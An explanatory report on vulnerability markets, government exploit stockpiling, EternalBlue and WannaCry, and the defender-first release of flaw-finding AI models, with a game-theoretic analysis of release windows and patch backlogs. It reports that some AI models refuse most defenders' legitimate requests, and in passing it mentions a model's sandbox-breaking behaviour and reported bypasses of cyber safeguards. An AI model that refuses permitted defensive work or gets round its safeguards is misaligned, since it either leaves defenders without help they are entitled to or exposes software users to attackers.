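Shorter exploit lives also increase demand. A government that wants uninterrupted access to a type of phone must replace its exploit about every seven years at d = 0.15 and twice a year at d = 2. If skilled sellers are scarce, these extra purchases can keep prices close to the most that buyers will pay. Buyers may also value access more, although v would have to rise more than eightfold to offset an increase in d from 0.15 to 2. The prediction of lower prices therefore fits the cheap end of the market, but the available prices at the expensive end are inconclusive.

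### Firms that warn only their subscribers

A buyer can also use a flaw for defence. In the early 2000s the security firm iDefense began paying for flaws and warning its own clients about them, while CERT/CC paid nothing and warned everyone. Kannan and Telang (2005), in *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, asked which arrangement was better for society. They expected the market to do better because payment should encourage more honest people to look for flaws.

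They found that an unregulated firm almost always does worse, because it gains when information leaks to attackers. Suppose an attack would cost each user $100 and a subscription protects fully against it. If attackers have a 10% chance of finding the flaw, a subscription is worth $10. If a leak raises that chance to 60%, a subscription is worth $60. A firm with 300 subscribers could then collect $18,000 instead of $3,000, while the expected losses of 700 users who don't subscribe rise from $7,000 to $42,000. The firm could cause such a leak just by failing to check who its subscribers are.

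If the firm can't leak, or chooses not to, social welfare improves, and under some conditions the market then does better than CERT/CC. Kannan and Telang preferred a publicly funded body that pays finders and warns everyone, which in their model always performs better than the market. The Zero Day Initiative partly resembles such a body, since it pays for flaws and reports them to the vendor. But its owner also gives its own customers early protection, so it still profits from knowing first.

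Rainer Böhme's *A Comparison of Market Approaches to Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2006) compared brokers like iDefense with three other market designs. He judged them by how much they reveal to the public about a product's security, whether they reward careful work, and how well they spread the risk of attacks.

In a bug challenge, the vendor offers a reward for a flaw and raises it until someone claims it, so a large unclaimed reward suggests that the software is secure. Cyber-insurance gives customers a reason to choose secure products if insurers charge less to cover them. An exploit derivative is a contract that pays, say, $100 if someone demonstrates a specified attack on a program before a certain date. If traders will pay $20 for it, they think the chance is about 20%. Someone who has found a flaw can buy the contract cheaply and profit by revealing it, and a vendor can bet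 on its own product. Böhme thought derivatives and insurance had advantages over brokers, whose prices and findings the public usually can't see. However, no large exchange for exploit derivatives has developed, and a trader who reveals a flaw to collect a payment may do so before the vendor has a patch.

### When a state keeps a flaw

A government protects its citizens and spies on its enemies, and both groups often use the same software. Tyler Moore, Allan Friedman and Ariel Procaccia modelled this conflict between two rival countries in *Would a "Cyber Warrior" Protect Us?* (2010). A country that finds a flaw can disclose it, which protects both countries, or keep it for an attack. They found that at least one of the countries does better by being aggressive. Disclosure is unattractive because the country loses a weapon and helps its rival fix the flaw.

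In a simpler calculation, keeping the flaw secret brings a country a gain of G, and a rival that also finds it causes a loss of L. The country should keep the flaw only if G is more than the chance of rediscovery times L. At RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, keeping it for a year is worthwhile unless the loss would be more than 17 times the gain. At an average of two rediscoveries a year, the chance is 86%, and disclosure is better if the loss would be more than about 1.2 times the gain. An agency that ignores losses to private companies, or to people in other countries, will keep too many flaws at any rate of rediscovery.

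Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev's *Timing of Cyber Conflict* (2014) concerns the next decision, when to use an exploit that a country has kept. They defined its stealth, S, as the chance that it will still work in the next period if the country uses it now, and its persistence, P, as the chance that it will still work if the country doesn't. Let V be the value of having the exploit at the start of a period, and w the value of a benefit one period later compared with the same benefit now. If the stakes today are s, using the exploit gives s + wSV, and waiting gives wPV. The country should use it when

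s ≥ w(P − S)V.

For example, suppose a die roll sets the stakes each month, with w at 0.9 and S at 0.3. If P is 0.9, the country should wait until it rolls a three or higher. If P falls to 0.5, it should use the exploit at once, whatever the roll. By this reasoning, AI that makes secret flaws expire sooner will lead some holders to use them sooner instead of disclosing them. Google's count of zero-day flaws in use rose from 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The rise fits the model, but a larger supply of exploits or better detection could also explain it.

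### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The American government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw. "Equities" here means the competing interests of its departments. The government set out the process in a classified document in 2010, revived it in 2014 and published the current charter in November 2017.

An agency that finds or obtains a flaw that is neither public nor known to the vendor must submit it to a secretariat. The charter places the secretariat in the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department agency that intercepts foreign communications. The secretariat tells the other participants within one business day, and they have five business days to agree or object. Disputes go to the Equities Review Board, which votes if its members can't reach a consensus. The members come from ten departments and agencies, including the CIA,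 the Treasury and the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and State. If the decision is to disclose the flaw, the agency that submitted it normally reports it to the vendor within seven business days.

The charter favours disclosure unless there is an overriding interest in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. To assess the risk of leaving the flaw unpatched, the board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to discover the flaw, how much damage attackers could do, and whether users would install a patch. It weighs this risk against what the exploit can achieve, whether other means would achieve the same, and whether disclosure would reveal earlier operations. It also considers the effects on American companies and on relations with other countries. Once a year, the board reviews each flaw it has decided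 to withhold.

Annual review made sense when others seldom found the same flaws. But at a rate of two rediscoveries per flaw each year, someone else will probably find a retained flaw long before the board reviews it again.

Buying exploits creates another gap, because the charter lets agreements with private companies and foreign partners restrict disclosure. In 2016 the FBI paid a firm to unlock the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino mass shooters. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* lists the price as $900,000. The bureau said it had not bought the technical details, so it had nothing to submit for review. A seller who wants a flaw to stay unpatched can therefore sell the use of an exploit without explaining how it works.

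The government has published little about the outcomes. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. The rest included flaws that vendors had fixed first and flaws the agency had kept. The figure does not show how long the agency had used a flaw before disclosing it, or how serious the undisclosed ones were.

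Congress has since required an annual report with an unclassified part. According to the report for the 2023 fiscal year, made public in 2025, the government disclosed 39 flaws. Ten of them came from earlier years, which shows that the board sometimes reverses a decision to keep a flaw. The report did not give the number of flaws the government still kept, so outsiders can't work out what share it discloses.

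### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The best-known flaw from an American stockpile was in SMBv1, an old protocol that Windows computers used to share files. The NSA wrote an exploit for it, EternalBlue, that could take over a machine across a network without a password or any action by its user. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used the exploit for more than five years. Officials had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to disclose to Microsoft, but the exploit produced exceptional intelligence, and they kept the flaw secret.

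The NSA lost control of the exploit, though nobody has publicly established when or how. On 13 August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing other NSA tools, and in January 2017 it advertised a set for Windows. The NSA warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, according to the Post. Microsoft postponed its February security updates and released a patch on 14 March. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April.

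On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, someone released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread by itself between unpatched computers. It encrypted files and demanded a ransom. Within days it had infected more than 200,000 computers in some 150 countries and disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England, where hospitals cancelled operations and turned ambulances away. Marcus Hutchins slowed it the same day by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran. Microsoft also released free patches for versions of Windows it no longer routinely supported, such as Windows XP. The American government later blamed North Korea for the attack.

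A second program, NotPetya, used EternalBlue and other methods on 27 June. It began in Ukraine, spread to multinational companies and caused damage that the White House estimated at more than $10 billion. The United States and Britain attributed it to the Russian military.

Another group may have benefited from the NSA's tools before the thieves did. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese espionage group had used a variant of another NSA tool since March 2016, over a year before the Shadow Brokers published the original. To install the variant, the group exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft fixed in March 2017, in the same patch as the flaw EternalBlue used. Symantec thought the group might have copied the NSA's methods after seeing them in an attack. If so, others can learn an exploit by seeing it used, even if nobody leaks or steals it.

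### The agencies' defence and the replies to it

Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, argued in August 2017 that the government should not disclose every flaw it holds, because spying on foreign governments and terrorists often depends on such flaws and rivals would not give up their own. He put much of the blame for WannaCry and NotPetya on organisations that had failed to update, since both attacked software for which a patch or a newer version was available. Other officials say that exploits help them identify attackers, and that the police can use a flaw to read a suspect's messages without asking companies to weaken encryption for everyone.

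Reporting the flaw to Microsoft earlier would not have guaranteed safety. The company patched a similar Windows flaw in October 2008, but the Conficker worm was spreading through unpatched machines the next month. The NSA's critics reply that Microsoft could have fixed the SMBv1 flaw five years before WannaCry, which would have given users time to install the patch or replace their computers. The attackers would also have had to write their own exploit instead of using one the NSA had spent years improving.

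Agencies have also justified keeping flaws secret by arguing that "nobody but us" (NOBUS) has the skill to find or use them. RAND's low rediscovery rate supports this argument for some flaws, but it does not account for theft. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the loss of EternalBlue to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the American military. The argument is weaker still if an AI model can do what once required an agency's specialists.

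The case for keeping a flaw secret is strongest when the flaw is found in a few important targets and little else. It is weak for a flaw like the one EternalBlue exploited, which could let malware spread through hospitals and companies around the world. The people who decided to keep that flaw secret received the intelligence, while others suffered most of the damage when the exploit leaked.

### How an AI developer differs from an exclusive buyer

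An AI developer that finds flaws in bulk also holds secrets that attackers would want. In November 2026, Anthropic's public ledger contained several times as many findings as the company had reported to open-source projects. Until maintainers receive a report, their users are as exposed as if a government were keeping the flaw secret, and someone who stole the developer's findings could learn just as much as from a government's stockpile.

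Anthropic's incentives are different, though. No customer's payments to it depend on a flaw staying open, and each repair helps show that its model is useful. Its policy sets a deadline for disclosing flaws, which a broker's contract would forbid.

A developer's incentive to keep the tool scarce is closer to an exclusive buyer's. If customers pay extra for a flaw-finding model that others can't use, v in the pricing formula is the extra income per year, and d is the rate at which rivals release something comparable. Repairing one flaw hardly reduces this income, because the model can find others. A developer can therefore want every flaw it reports to be fixed while preferring that few people have the means to find more. Kannan and Telang's argument also applies, since defenders will pay more for access if attackers are becoming more dangerous.

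Restricting access also costs the developer sales. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) models a company that loses money for as long as it delays a general release, which gives it a reason to end the restriction early. Restricting access benefits the developer only if the chosen customers spend more than the public would have, or if it brings another advantage, such as influence with governments.

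A developer would be much more like an exclusive buyer if it sold the tool to an intelligence agency that was free to keep the flaws it found secret. The developer would then earn money from flaws that nobody was going to repair. It could avoid this by requiring every customer to report flaws to the vendor, but an agency that wanted the tool for spying would be unlikely to agree.

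## Giving a new AI model to defenders first

In a defender-first release, an AI developer lets chosen defenders use a flaw-finding model to repair flaws before it gives anyone else access. Anthropic and OpenAI both released models this way in 2026. Until others get access, defenders have a better model than attackers, and the difference between what the two sides can do is called the capability gap. The developer has to decide how long to keep the model from others, and a group of computer scientists calculated how long that period should be.

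### Project Glasswing's terms

Most of the partners that Anthropic named in April 2026 were large technology companies, such as Amazon Web Services, Google and NVIDIA. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received Mythos Preview to search their own code and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits, or about $2 million for each organisation if they shared it equally. After the preview, participants would pay $25 for each million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 for each million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. It promised a public report within 90 days but did not say when the restriction would end.

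In May, Anthropic said it had not released the model to everyone because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Without them, it said, almost anyone could exploit flawed software far more cheaply. Organisations outside the programme could scan their code with Claude Security, a product that at the time used Anthropic's public models. Qualifying customers could also ask for the tools that partners had built around Mythos Preview, including a program that maps a codebase and divides the search for flaws among several AI agents.

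On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before it got access. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. It expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months. It also thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools.

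### General release with safeguards

A week later Anthropic released a model of this class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the upgrade that Glasswing members received, but adds classifiers, programs that detect risky requests. When these detect a request for cybersecurity work, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), this fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, and more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, a general method of defeating the safeguards. Both models cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 40% of the price of Mythos Preview.

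The government order that shut off both models came three days later. It gave no details, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood that officials believed they had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards. Mythos 5 was available again by August.

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had until then given vetted security teams fewer blocks on its less capable models. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) and Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describe the three tiers:

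| Tier | Additional work it allows | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, checking flaws | Security teams, infrastructure operators, small security firms, maintainers, and researchers with a record of reporting flaws |
| Red Team | Simulated attacks on systems that the user may test | Organisations only |
| Specialized | Tests of power grids, flight systems and payments between banks | A small group that Anthropic vets with the American government |

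Glasswing members moved to the Specialized tier. Anthropic kept the division between public and verified users when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than the previous version, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and Anthropic said the model's safeguards were just as robust.

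### OpenAI's limits on Astra

OpenAI announced its own programme, Daybreak, in May. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* describes the two tiers the programme has had since August. Members of Daybreak Blue use OpenAI's general models, with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Daybreak Red gives approved organisations models that OpenAI trained specifically for work such as finding flaws and writing exploits.

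That month OpenAI also paused work related to Astra, its next general model, because it could not rule out that Astra could write working exploits for zero-day flaws of every severity. Fadilpašić reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026) that OpenAI went ahead with the release in September, but only the limited group of testers got the model's full cyber capabilities.

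In November, OpenAI announced a specialised model for finding flaws and developing fixes in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Only a limited number of Daybreak Red customers received the model at first. OpenAI says it outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, even those that Astra doesn't refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays a CyberScoop report. Both companies now have a public model that declines the riskiest work and a restricted one that will do it.

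OpenAI has been widening access to Daybreak as a whole. By September, 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026). OpenAI then committed $1 billion to subsidise access, training and support for water and electricity suppliers, local governments, smaller banks, non-profits and open-source projects. The subsidies started in the United States, and OpenAI planned to extend them to partner countries within weeks.

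### A race with a head start

Landolt and colleagues describe defender-first release as a game with three players. A laboratory has a new AI model, and a defender and an attacker are both looking for the same flaws. The laboratory moves first by choosing a window, W, the number of weeks for which only the defender gets the new model. W can range from 0, which gives both sides the model at once, to 48. The laboratory can also choose an embargo, which leaves both sides with the previous model throughout.

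In the race that follows, the defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and release it, and users install the patch over the next nine weeks. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also build an exploit from it instead of searching for the flaw.

Each side takes one step a week on one flaw. The chance that a step succeeds depends on which AI model the player has, and after a failure the player can try again the next week. The two models in the Mythos Preview case have these success rates:

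| Step | Player | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Both | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Write an exploit | Attacker | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Build an exploit from a patch | Attacker | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Write a patch | Defender | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test the patch | Defender | 0.29 | 0.37 |

A step with a weekly success rate of 0.25 takes four weeks on average, so the average length of the whole job is the sum of 1/rate for each step. The next table applies this calculation to a single flaw, with one week allowed for releasing the patch. It excludes exploits built from patches.

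| Who has Mythos Preview | Defender releases a patch after | Attacker has an exploit after | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 |
| Both | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 |
| Defender only | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 |
| Attacker only | 13.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks | Attacker, by 6.1 |

Giving the new model to both sides doubles the attacker's lead, although it also makes the defender faster. The lead matters because each week of attacks does one unit of damage while nobody has the patch, and less as users install it. An attacker who starts three weeks before the patch's release does 3 units of damage by then and another 4 while users install it. One who starts two weeks after the release does about 3 in total.

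Landolt and colleagues find each side's best strategy by working backwards from week 48. Nothing can happen after that week, so they can calculate the best choices for it in every possible situation, such as when a patch is ready for testing and the attacker already has an exploit. This gives them the value of each situation, which they use to solve week 47, and so on back to the first week. The attacker's gain equals the defender's loss, so the game has a single value, V, which is minus the expected damage.

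They repeat this for every window and for the embargo, and the laboratory chooses the option with the highest payoff:

U = u − c × ℓ

Here u is the defender's welfare, which is V minus a small penalty for each step the defender takes. The laboratory loses c for each week it holds the model back, and ℓ is the number of weeks the attacker goes without the model, which is W in a defender-first release and 48 under an embargo. Landolt and colleagues set c at 0.05, so the laboratory's loss from a week's delay is equal to 5% of a week's damage from attacks on a completely unpatched flaw.

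### What the calculation found

In the main case, which has two flaws, both sides moved together from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, through three later models to Mythos Preview. Attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34, and the defender's welfare hardly improved, from −13.79 to −13.22. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had only Opus 4.6, welfare rose to −9.47 and attack frequency fell to 0.26. Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders benefit from having a better model than attackers, and hardly at all from better models that both sides have.

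The best window for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks. It improved welfare by 3.48 compared with immediate general release, nearly all of the 3.75 difference between −13.22 and −9.47. The laboratory lost 0.05 for each week of delay, or 1.2 in total, which leaves a net gain of 2.28.

Landolt and colleagues also tested whether errors in the success rates would change the laboratory's choice. For each of four successive model releases, they drew 150 random sets of rates around their estimates and solved a version of the game with a single flaw again for each set. Giving the defender early access was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws, and the share was highest for Mythos Preview.

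### How long the real head start lasted

A 168-day window starting on 7 April would have ended on 22 September. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public after only 63 days. In the game, however, the window ends when the attacker gets the new model's abilities, and Fable 5's safeguards are meant to withhold the dangerous ones. If those safeguards have worked, the window was still open on 10 November, after 217 days. If attackers soon got around them, the window was much shorter than the recommended 168 days.

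Partners did not all have the same head start. The first had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the April announcement. Others joined in June, eight weeks after the announcement and one week before Fable came out. A water company in this second group therefore depended on Fable's safeguards for nearly all of its advantage over attackers.

By November the public models were also catching up in skill. In Anthropic's tests on 1,829 published flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards switched off, found 81.3%. Mythos missed little more than half as many flaws as Opus, so its lead was still useful. But with Opus this capable, more of the gap between verified and ordinary users now comes from its safeguards and less from a difference in skill. In the game, the attacker has a weaker model and can't close the gap by defeating a safeguard.

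### What the result depends on

The game's assumptions almost guarantee some advantage for early access. When one side's gain is the other's loss, slowing the attacker can never hurt the defender, so only the cost of delay can make immediate release better for the laboratory. Landolt and colleagues found no public data on that cost. They first tried a range of costs on an artificial example, and chose 0.05 because it was among the values for which the best window is neither zero nor the whole period. In the Mythos Preview case, early access remained the best choice at every cost they examined, but the length of the window varied. By the figures above, a 24-week window is worse than immediate release once a week's delay costs more than about 0.145, although a shorter window may still be worthwhile.

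The laboratory in the game also counts the defender's whole gain as its own. A real company counts only part of it, much as the vendor in Arora, Telang and Xu's model bears only part of its users' losses. A laboratory that counts less than about a third of the gain loses more from the 24-week window than it gets back. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory may choose a shorter window than is best for society.

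The success rates are estimates, not measurements. Landolt and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to play five experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, and to estimate the rates from test results and other evidence. Five roles played by one model may share the same mistakes. The random draws capture only the differences between their answers, so the 80% to 95% figures barely account for an error that all five made.

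The attacker's lead with Mythos Preview depends heavily on the panel's estimate that the model was 86% better than Opus 4.6 at writing exploits but less than 30% better at writing and testing patches. If it had been only 29% better at writing exploits, the attacker's average lead after a general release would be about 1.4 weeks, roughly the same as with Opus 4.6, and general release would look much less dangerous. At the panel's rates for GPT-4o, the defender is ahead, taking an average of 34.7 weeks against the attacker's 39.3, so having fewer steps does not guarantee the attacker a lead.

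The best window also depends on the number of flaws. With one flaw the median was 12 weeks, half as long as with two. Landolt and colleagues never considered more than three because the calculation grows too quickly with each added flaw. Most Glasswing partners found hundreds of serious flaws each in the first month. A defender with that many has to decide what to repair first, and the game is of little use for estimating how much time that needs.

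Users probably install patches too quickly in the game. Landolt and colleagues set nine weeks as the time by which everyone has the patch, but the report they took this figure from gives 63 days as the average time organisations need to fix a flaw. If installation proceeds steadily, the average user in the game waits only about half that long. The defender can also see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can. For these reasons, the direction of the result is much more believable than the figure of 168 days.

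### Excluded and neglectful defenders

Every defender in the game has the new model during the window. Suppose instead that only some do, and that the others are no better or worse off than they would be after a general release. If the chosen defenders look after a share s of the software at risk, the gain from a 24-week window falls from 3.48 to 3.48 × s, while the loss from the delay stays at 1.2. The window is then better than immediate release only if s is more than about 34%. If the laboratory also counts only half of the defenders' gain, s must be more than about 69%.

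Anthropic's partners probably maintain a large share of the software that many organisations use, since they make operating systems, browsers and cloud services. They probably maintain a much smaller share of specialised software, such as control systems for factories. An attacker can also move from software that chosen defenders have repaired to software that nobody has searched. The single attacker in the game takes only one step a week, so spending fewer weeks on protected software leaves more weeks for other software.

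By a rough measure based on the average times in the table, the restriction helps an excluded defender only if the chance that attackers have the new model or a comparable one is below about 35%. If attackers don't have such a model, the excluded defender is 1.5 weeks behind them, compared with 3.1 weeks after a general release. If attackers get one through a leak, a rival's release or a failed safeguard, the defender is 6.1 weeks behind. The chance that attackers have one rises as the window continues, so even defenders who supported the restriction at first have reason to want access later.

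The game also assumes that the defender always wants to patch as soon as possible. A defender with the new model has an average lead of only 1.5 weeks on a single flaw, and loses it by patching two weeks late. The restriction still delays the attacker, who needs 4.6 weeks longer to write an exploit without Mythos Preview. For users of neglected software, this delay only postpones the harm unless somebody fixes the flaw in that time.

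A longer period of early access may even encourage vendors to delay repairs. A vendor that bears little of its users' losses has little reason to hurry while attackers have weaker tools, just as it has little reason to hurry while a flaw is secret. A fixed date for general release would put pressure on the vendor because attackers would become faster on that day. Anthropic set no such date in its April announcement, but its June estimate that rivals would catch up in 6 to 12 months gave partners a rough deadline.

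Even if some defenders are excluded or slow, a given defender is still safer with the new model than without it, as long as attackers don't have it. The claims that a 24-week window is best for everyone and that a laboratory would choose it depend much more on who has access and how quickly they act.

### The dispute over who has to wait

Critics object that smaller defenders have to wait for access while the chosen firms benefit. Anthropic picked partners whose failure would affect very large numbers of people, so a town's water utility or a small hospital was unlikely to qualify. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security in June that a capability "barely moves the needle" for the industry when only 200 organisations have it. He wanted everyone to be able to search their own code and systems.

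The developers may also profit from the arrangement. The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* pointed out that Anthropic sells Claude Security as protection against the kind of attack Project Glasswing publicises. Willison, who supported the restriction, agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to attract attention.

Some security specialists have the opposite worry. When Anthropic released Fable 5, Jamie Moles of the security company ExtraHop questioned the need for a public version, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces*. Andrew Rubin, who runs the security company Illumio, doubted that safeguards on a public model would stop attackers from using its underlying abilities. If he is right, a general release with safeguards ends defenders' head start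 over attackers while still blocking researchers who follow the rules.

One argument for starting with large vendors is that their patches protect people who never use the AI model. A hospital doesn't need Mythos to benefit from a repair to Windows. This argument holds for widely used products, but not for a program that the hospital's own staff wrote, or for a medical device whose maker has no access to the model.

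For those cases, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) proposed sharing the model's results without giving people direct access to it. Since August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to use Mythos to scan code they own. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but they can't ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos into their products in the same way, and it set up a $35 million fund of credits for organisations that help secure open-source software.

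This seems better than adding more partners, because it separates the help defenders need from the abilities attackers want, though not completely. Someone who has stolen a company's code could pass it off as their own and get a useful list of its flaws. The arrangement also leaves out researchers who examine other people's products, since the scans cover only code the customer owns.

OpenAI made a similar promise to smaller defenders when it announced the $1 billion commitment in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. A week earlier, it and more than 100 other companies had signed an open letter urging AI developers to support defenders, especially those who run critical infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services* quotes OpenAI as saying the benefits should "reach beyond the largest companies and best-resourced security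 teams". The money is credit for OpenAI's own products, and the company wants recipients to use it within six months. That gives a utility a reason to start soon, but credit doesn't pay for the staff who must check and install repairs, so the training and technical help may matter more.

Members of a programme can also get much less than full access. According to OpenAI's figures in TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, its general model GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of a set of defenders' requests by default and 2.0% in Daybreak Blue, the first tier. The specialised model in Daybreak Red answered 95%. TechRadar could not check these figures, and the requests may have been unusually risky, but the figures suggest that for some work the first tier gave defenders little more than they had by default.

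Anthropic's lowest tier, Defense access, removed few of the blocks in a test of multistage attacks on ten simulated systems, with five attempts at each. The safeguards stopped all 50 attempts by Opus 5.5 for an ordinary user and 46 for a user with Defense access. They stopped none for a user with Red Team access, and 34 of those attempts succeeded. Defense access isn't meant for such attacks, so many of the blocks were presumably deliberate. But a defender may have to do some of the same work to prove that a flaw is dangerous, and an individual researcher cannot apply for Red Team access.

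Researchers told TechCrunch in November that Daybreak Blue's limits left them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, The Vanguard USA reported. This disadvantage grows as open-weight models improve. As long as they are clearly weaker than the restricted models, the restriction slows attackers too. Once they are nearly as good, it slows only the researchers, which puts them in the position of the defender 6.1 weeks behind.

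## When flaws are found faster than they can be fixed

Early access to a flaw-finding model gives maintainers more flaws to repair but no more time to repair them. A few people check the reports, write fixes and release them. If reports arrive faster than these people can handle them, the backlog grows whether or not outsiders know of the flaws.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose λ reports arrive each day and the team can handle μ of them. If λ is larger than μ, the backlog grows by (λ − μ)T in T days. A team that can handle 3 reports a day but receives 5 has 200 waiting after 100 days. If it takes them in order, a report that arrives then will wait about 67 days.

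Delays rise sharply before the team reaches its limit. When reports arrive at random and repair times vary at random, a standard result in queueing theory gives the average time from a report's arrival to its repair as 1/(μ − λ) days, where λ is the average number of reports that arrive per day and μ is the average number the team can repair per day. If the team can repair 3 a day, an increase in arrivals from 2 a day to 2.9 raises the average time from one day to ten.

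Neither formula depends on who knows about the flaws, but secrecy affects how much harm a flaw does before it is repaired. In the earlier deadline example, users lost 1 unit a day from a secret flaw and 4 from a public one, so with a backlog of 200 flaws they would lose 200 units a day if the flaws were secret and 800 if they were public. That is a good reason to keep a backlog secret if outsiders are slow to find the same flaws. However, secrecy can lower μ, because people who don't know about a flaw can't help repair it.

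An overloaded team can reduce the harm by choosing what to repair first. It does best to rank flaws by the damage they do per day divided by the days of work they need, and to start with the highest. Suppose one flaw does 4 units of damage a day and takes four days to fix, and another does 2 units a day and takes one day. Starting with the first flaw leads to 26 units of damage in total, and starting with the second leads to 22. Maintainers need reliable severity ratings to rank flaws this way. Disclosure deadlines can disrupt the order by pushing maintainers towards whichever flaw is about to become public.

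A backlog also makes a quick patch more expensive, because finishing one flaw early means leaving others. If the cost rises fourfold, an ordinary flaw becomes like the difficult one in the deadline example, which cost 3,600/t to patch:

| Deadline | Maintainer patches on | Cost of the patch | Users' losses | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | day 60 | 60 | 150 | 210 |
| 45 days | day 60 | 60 | 105 | 165 |
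| 60 days | day 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| 90 days | day 90 | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| None | day 120 | 30 | 120 | 150 |

For an overloaded maintainer, a 30-day deadline is the worst choice, and the old 90-day convention is nearly as good as the best. The planned move to 30 days makes sense for such a maintainer only if AI reduces the effort of patching by about as much as the backlog increases it.

### From candidate to patch

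Anthropic publishes a dashboard that shows how many flaws its models have found in open-source software and what happened to them. The definitions in the next table come from the dashboard and from *About this dashboard* (2026).

| Stage | Count on 2 November 2026 | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Distinct crashes or suspected flaws, before anyone has checked them |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside security firms have assessed |
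| Confirmed | 6,009 | Those the firms judged real, including known flaws and ones the maintainer may decline to fix |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | Reports to maintainers that a firm had checked |
| Reported directly | 3,225 | Reports without that check, which may be false alarms |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that the maintainer has answered |
| Patched | 629 | Flaws for which a fix appeared after the report |

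Of the 5,087 reports, 63% had no independent check. Anthropic sends some of these unchecked reports because maintainers have asked for everything the model finds.

The numbers of candidate flaws and reported flaws have grown much faster than the number patched. In its update of 22 May, Anthropic counted 23,019 candidates. By then it had reported 1,129 flaws without review and roughly 355 serious ones after review, a total of at least about 1,500. Maintainers had patched at least 75. From then until 2 November, the models produced about 91 candidates a day, while the number of reported flaws rose by no more than about 22 a day and the number patched by no more than about 3.

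Maintainers received more reports than these figures suggest. In October Anthropic said it had sent them nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026). The November count is only 3,225 because Anthropic discovered that many reports duplicated its other findings and stopped counting them, along with some that it withdrew. About a third of the unreviewed reports therefore seem to have created extra work for maintainers without identifying a new flaw.

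At 3.4 patches a day, the highest rate consistent with the May figures, maintainers would need more than three and a half years to patch the other 4,458 reported flaws. Not all of them need patches, since some are false alarms and others are too minor to matter. The reports are spread over 680 projects, an average of seven or eight each. Every project has its own queue, so some may finish within weeks while others fall further behind.

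In May, Anthropic said the patch count was low because many reports were still within their 90-day disclosure window, some maintainers had probably released fixes without an advisory, and maintainers were overloaded. It also said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported, so the average left out repairs that were still unfinished, including the slowest.

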